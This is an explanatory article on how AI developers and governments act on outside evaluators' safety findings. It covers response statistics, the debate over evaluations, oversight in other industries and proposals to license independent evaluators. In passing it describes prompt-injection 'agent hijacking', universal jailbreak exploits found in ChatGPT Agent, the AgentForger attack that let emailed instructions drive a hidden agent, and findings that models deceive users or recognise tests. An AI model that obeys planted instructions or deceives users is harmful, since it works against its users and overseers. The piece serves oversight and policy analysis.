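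Many findings call for no response, such as a finding that a model is good at mathematics. The team therefore kept the 211 findings that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a credible safety hazard as defined in frontier developers' own published frameworks. Using the developers' definitions makes it harder for companies to dismiss the list as outsiders' concerns. Of these findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance.

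For each of the 179 findings, the team looked for a specific measure in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A measure counted only if the company described it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. The team found no such response to 154 of the findings (86%).

Governments did little more than developers. The team documented policymakers taking up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

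### Unanswered or unreported?

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on without saying so. If an evaluator reports a jailbreak and the developer retrains its filter a week later, announcing "improved safety" without mentioning the report, the finding still counts as having no response. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154 findings with no response, they acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%, but nobody outside the companies knows the true figure.

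Counts of published safety tests have the same weakness. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 models and found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may still have tested many of those models in private.

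Some findings may also have had no response for reasons other than neglect. A company had less than four months to respond to an August 2026 report before the study came out. If the report concerned an open-weight model, the developer could not change copies people had already downloaded.

Relying on published reports could bias the result in either direction. They omit faults that a tester reported privately and the developer fixed before anyone wrote about them, which are probably the cases where evaluation works best. They also omit any damaging findings that developers kept from being published. A company can also announce a repair that doesn't work. OpenAI said it had blocked the jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5, but AISI could not properly test the repaired version.

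The 86% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often developers failed to act on these findings. It more directly measures how often the public cannot connect a known fault to a repair. The Belfer Center team similarly concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. An unannounced repair still protects customers, but they can't tell whether it was made.

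### Faults that developers fixed

Government testers have had some clear successes. In 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent and, with help from the agent itself, found two new security flaws of a traditional kind. Its staff then combined them with an "agent hijacking" attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

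AISI worked on the same product's safeguards against biological misuse. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, describes a weekly cycle of testing on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that began in May 2025, with access to non-public tools. VentureBeat reported that red teams found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent, and it attributed the breakthrough to AISI's access to the agent's internal reasoning. Separately, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI's engineers deployed fixes before the launch.

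Private testers can get quick fixes too. In June 2026, the security firm Zenity told OpenAI about AgentForger, an attack that set up a hidden agent. The attacker could then email instructions to the agent, which would carry them out and email back the results. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI accepted the finding within a day and had fixed the flaw by June 8, four days after Zenity disclosed it. Other responses were slower or only partial. Three companies improved their face-analysis products after Gender Shades, and OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss.

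In most of the quick repairs, the tester could demonstrate the flaw, the developer could reproduce it, and both could tell when the attack had stopped working. A finding that a model deceives its users or recognises tests is much harder to act on, because no engineer can remove the fault by changing a few lines of code. Sometimes there is no fault to repair. If a model is dangerously good at biology, the developer's main options are to add safeguards or keep the model from the public, and both may cost it money. The examples of quick repairs come largely from OpenAI's own accounts, and a company has little reason to publicise the reports it didn't act on.

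### Why companies rarely credit a fix

A developer may not know which report led to a fix, so crediting one evaluator would sometimes be a guess. The developer's own staff may have found the same fault, two outside groups may have reported versions of it, and the next model may behave differently for reasons nobody fully understands.

A developer may have reasons to keep quiet about what it fixed. Attackers can use an account of the repair to look for similar weaknesses. A dated statement that the company knew about a dangerous fault could help someone who later sues it. The evaluator has reason to want credit for the finding, but may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

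Ordinary software security has customs that address some of these problems. A serious flaw gets a public identification number, the notice usually names whoever found it, and users can see which version contains the fix. AI developers follow these customs for some flaws in their products, but no equivalent exists for a model that gives too much help with a biology question. An evaluator who wants to confirm a fix may also be unable to, since Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment.

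### Do evaluations do more harm than good?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think outside evaluations make the public less safe. They argue that a test for dangerous abilities prevents harm only if someone then stops the company from building or releasing the model. Hardly any law stops a company in this way. They think the money and talent that went into testing would have done more good in a campaign for such a law.

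The campaigners also object to where testing puts the burden of proof. At present, a company can continue its research until someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. Many leading experts warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree widely about the probability. Given that uncertainty, the campaigners think a company should have to prove that its research is safe before continuing. Evaluators cannot prove that a model is safe, as AISI acknowledges by refusing to certify any system as safe.

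A third worry is that evaluations may falsely reassure people. The public may take an evaluator's silence for approval, and a politician who hears that today's model can't yet help cause a catastrophe may pay less attention to the next one.

The Belfer figures show one binding action in 211 adverse findings, which gives the first objection some support. Companies' own rules don't make up for the lack of binding action. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes developers' safety frameworks as having "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes leave unclear who has the authority to decide. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) had already warned that evaluations were voluntary and at the companies' discretion, and that they needed to be used alongside other tools, such as incident reporting and monitoring after release.

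Defenders of evaluation reply that legislators can't easily require a test that nobody has developed. California offers some evidence for this. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI testing, notes that by July 2026 the state had considered several bills requiring audits and enacted none. Business groups opposing one of the bills had complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no settled standards for the work or the people doing it. Building up a body of competent evaluators removes that objection. Illinois has since made yearly audits compulsory from 2028.

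Defenders also point out that evaluators didn't put the burden of proof on the public. In the United States and Britain, a company may generally sell a new product until legislators decide otherwise. Until 1938, American drug makers did not have to show that their products were safe, and until 1962 they did not have to show that they worked. Congress passed both laws after disasters. UK AISI makes the more modest claim that independent tests help a developer decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, which can be true whatever the law requires.

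The two sides disagree mainly about whether voluntary testing leads to regulation or replaces it, and Anthropic's record can support either view. In 2024 it called for a testing regime that industry, government and academics would develop gradually. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory tests by qualified third parties, with the release of models that failed to meet high safety standards "blocked or reversed", as with unsafe aircraft. But Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under such a rule, the evaluator would still have to prove the danger. The campaigners make a strong case against relying on voluntary testing permanently, but they give little reason to stop testing.

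### How other industries follow up

The Belfer Center team compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that formal rules on access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies act more consistently. The table gives American examples of such rules.

| Field | Access | Duty to respond | Verification and follow-up |
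|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors may enter factories | The FDA can order a recall of dangerous food if the company refuses | Inspectors can return to check the repair |
| Drugs | Makers must give the FDA their trial results | A maker can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it | Makers must report serious side effects, and the FDA can demand more studies |
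| Aviation | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews each design before certifying it | The FAA can make a repair compulsory | Owners must keep records of the repair, which inspectors can check |
| Financial auditing | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms' work | A firm has 12 months to correct faults in its quality controls | The board publishes its criticisms if the repair is inadequate |
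| Frontier AI | Mostly whatever the developer grants | Usually none beyond the developer's own policy | Outsiders can retest an unreleased model only if the developer agrees |

In the energy sector, the closest parallel to embedded assessors is in nuclear power. On-site evaluations are common there, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

Public authorities can also act on a finding that a company refuses to accept. American Airlines' booking program once put the airline's own flights at the top of the results, even when they were longer or more expensive. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts that an audit exposed this, and that the airline's president defended it to Congress as the whole point of building the system. The government eventually wrote rules against the practice.

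These industries have an advantage over AI because engineers can calculate the load a wing must bear, whereas nobody can say what test score makes a model unsafe. Their oversight also fails at times. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and one of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

But developers could be required to reply to findings before the science is mature. A law could give a developer 60 days to state publicly what it had done about a serious finding, or why it disagreed, and let it share sensitive details only with a regulator. The replies would show which of the 154 apparently unanswered findings companies had dealt with and which they had ignored, though the law would not force developers to fix anything.

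*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. That organisation can fine or expel its members largely because federal law requires most brokers to join.

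### Independent verification organisations

Another proposal is to license evaluators. A public or other independent authority would approve expert bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether AI systems meet set requirements. Most American laws and bills on IVOs focus on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues think this is too narrow, and want IVOs to serve the businesses and public bodies that use AI and the people it affects.

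The use would then determine what needs checking. A company might use one model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening might justify an IVO. The evaluator of a tutoring program built on a frontier model would need approval for work on both education and AI, and would report its findings to schools, teachers and parents as well as the companies. The findings would apply only to the version and use the evaluator had tested.

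Before starting, the IVO would record its question, its methods and the evidence it needed. If the company refused to provide something, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If the IVO found a serious fault, it would describe it and say what evidence would show that it had been repaired. The company would then have to document its repair or its reasons for disagreeing, and the IVO would test again, partly to check that the repair had not broken something else. Kalkar and colleagues want an IVO's findings to serve as "evidence, not verdicts", so regulators and courts would decide on any penalty.

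Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, but a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. Evaluators would submit plans with their bids, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay for each completed stage of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The fund would also keep a reserve for retesting that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

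Kalkar and colleagues base the plan partly on past failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many risky mortgage securities got top ratings. Drug companies, by contrast, have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992 but can't choose a different regulator. A voluntary fund is weaker because it can leave the overseer dependent on the company. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what users may post, but the board still relies on Meta for more money.

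California became the first state to set up a system for approving IVOs when its governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, according to the California State Senate. Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five IVOs. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department.

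### Objections to the IVO plan

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of SB 813 that would have let a seven-member commission set the standards. It argued that seven people could not know enough about fields as different as healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. The final law has a state agency approve IVOs, but the agency also needs that expertise. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many questions still have no reliable test, and they worry that a profitable evaluation industry would reduce its work to checklists. They would phase in requirements as the methods improved.

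Licensed evaluators might also share blind spots. Curi reports that critics have attacked some current evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and people into work on catastrophic AI risk. Kalkar and colleagues fear an ideological "monoculture", and admit that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to detect than financial ones. They have priorities of their own, since they want to move attention towards everyday harms, and all four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which might benefit from a bigger market. Their answer is that legislators, not evaluators, should decide which risks matter.

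Legal protection could make weak evaluations attractive. In Connecticut, a company that passes an evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would shield IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. If a law combined both provisions, a careless evaluation could help a company in court while the evaluator faced little risk of being sued.

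The plan also depends on requiring developers to hire an IVO, which California has not done. SB 813 makes hiring one voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can decline.
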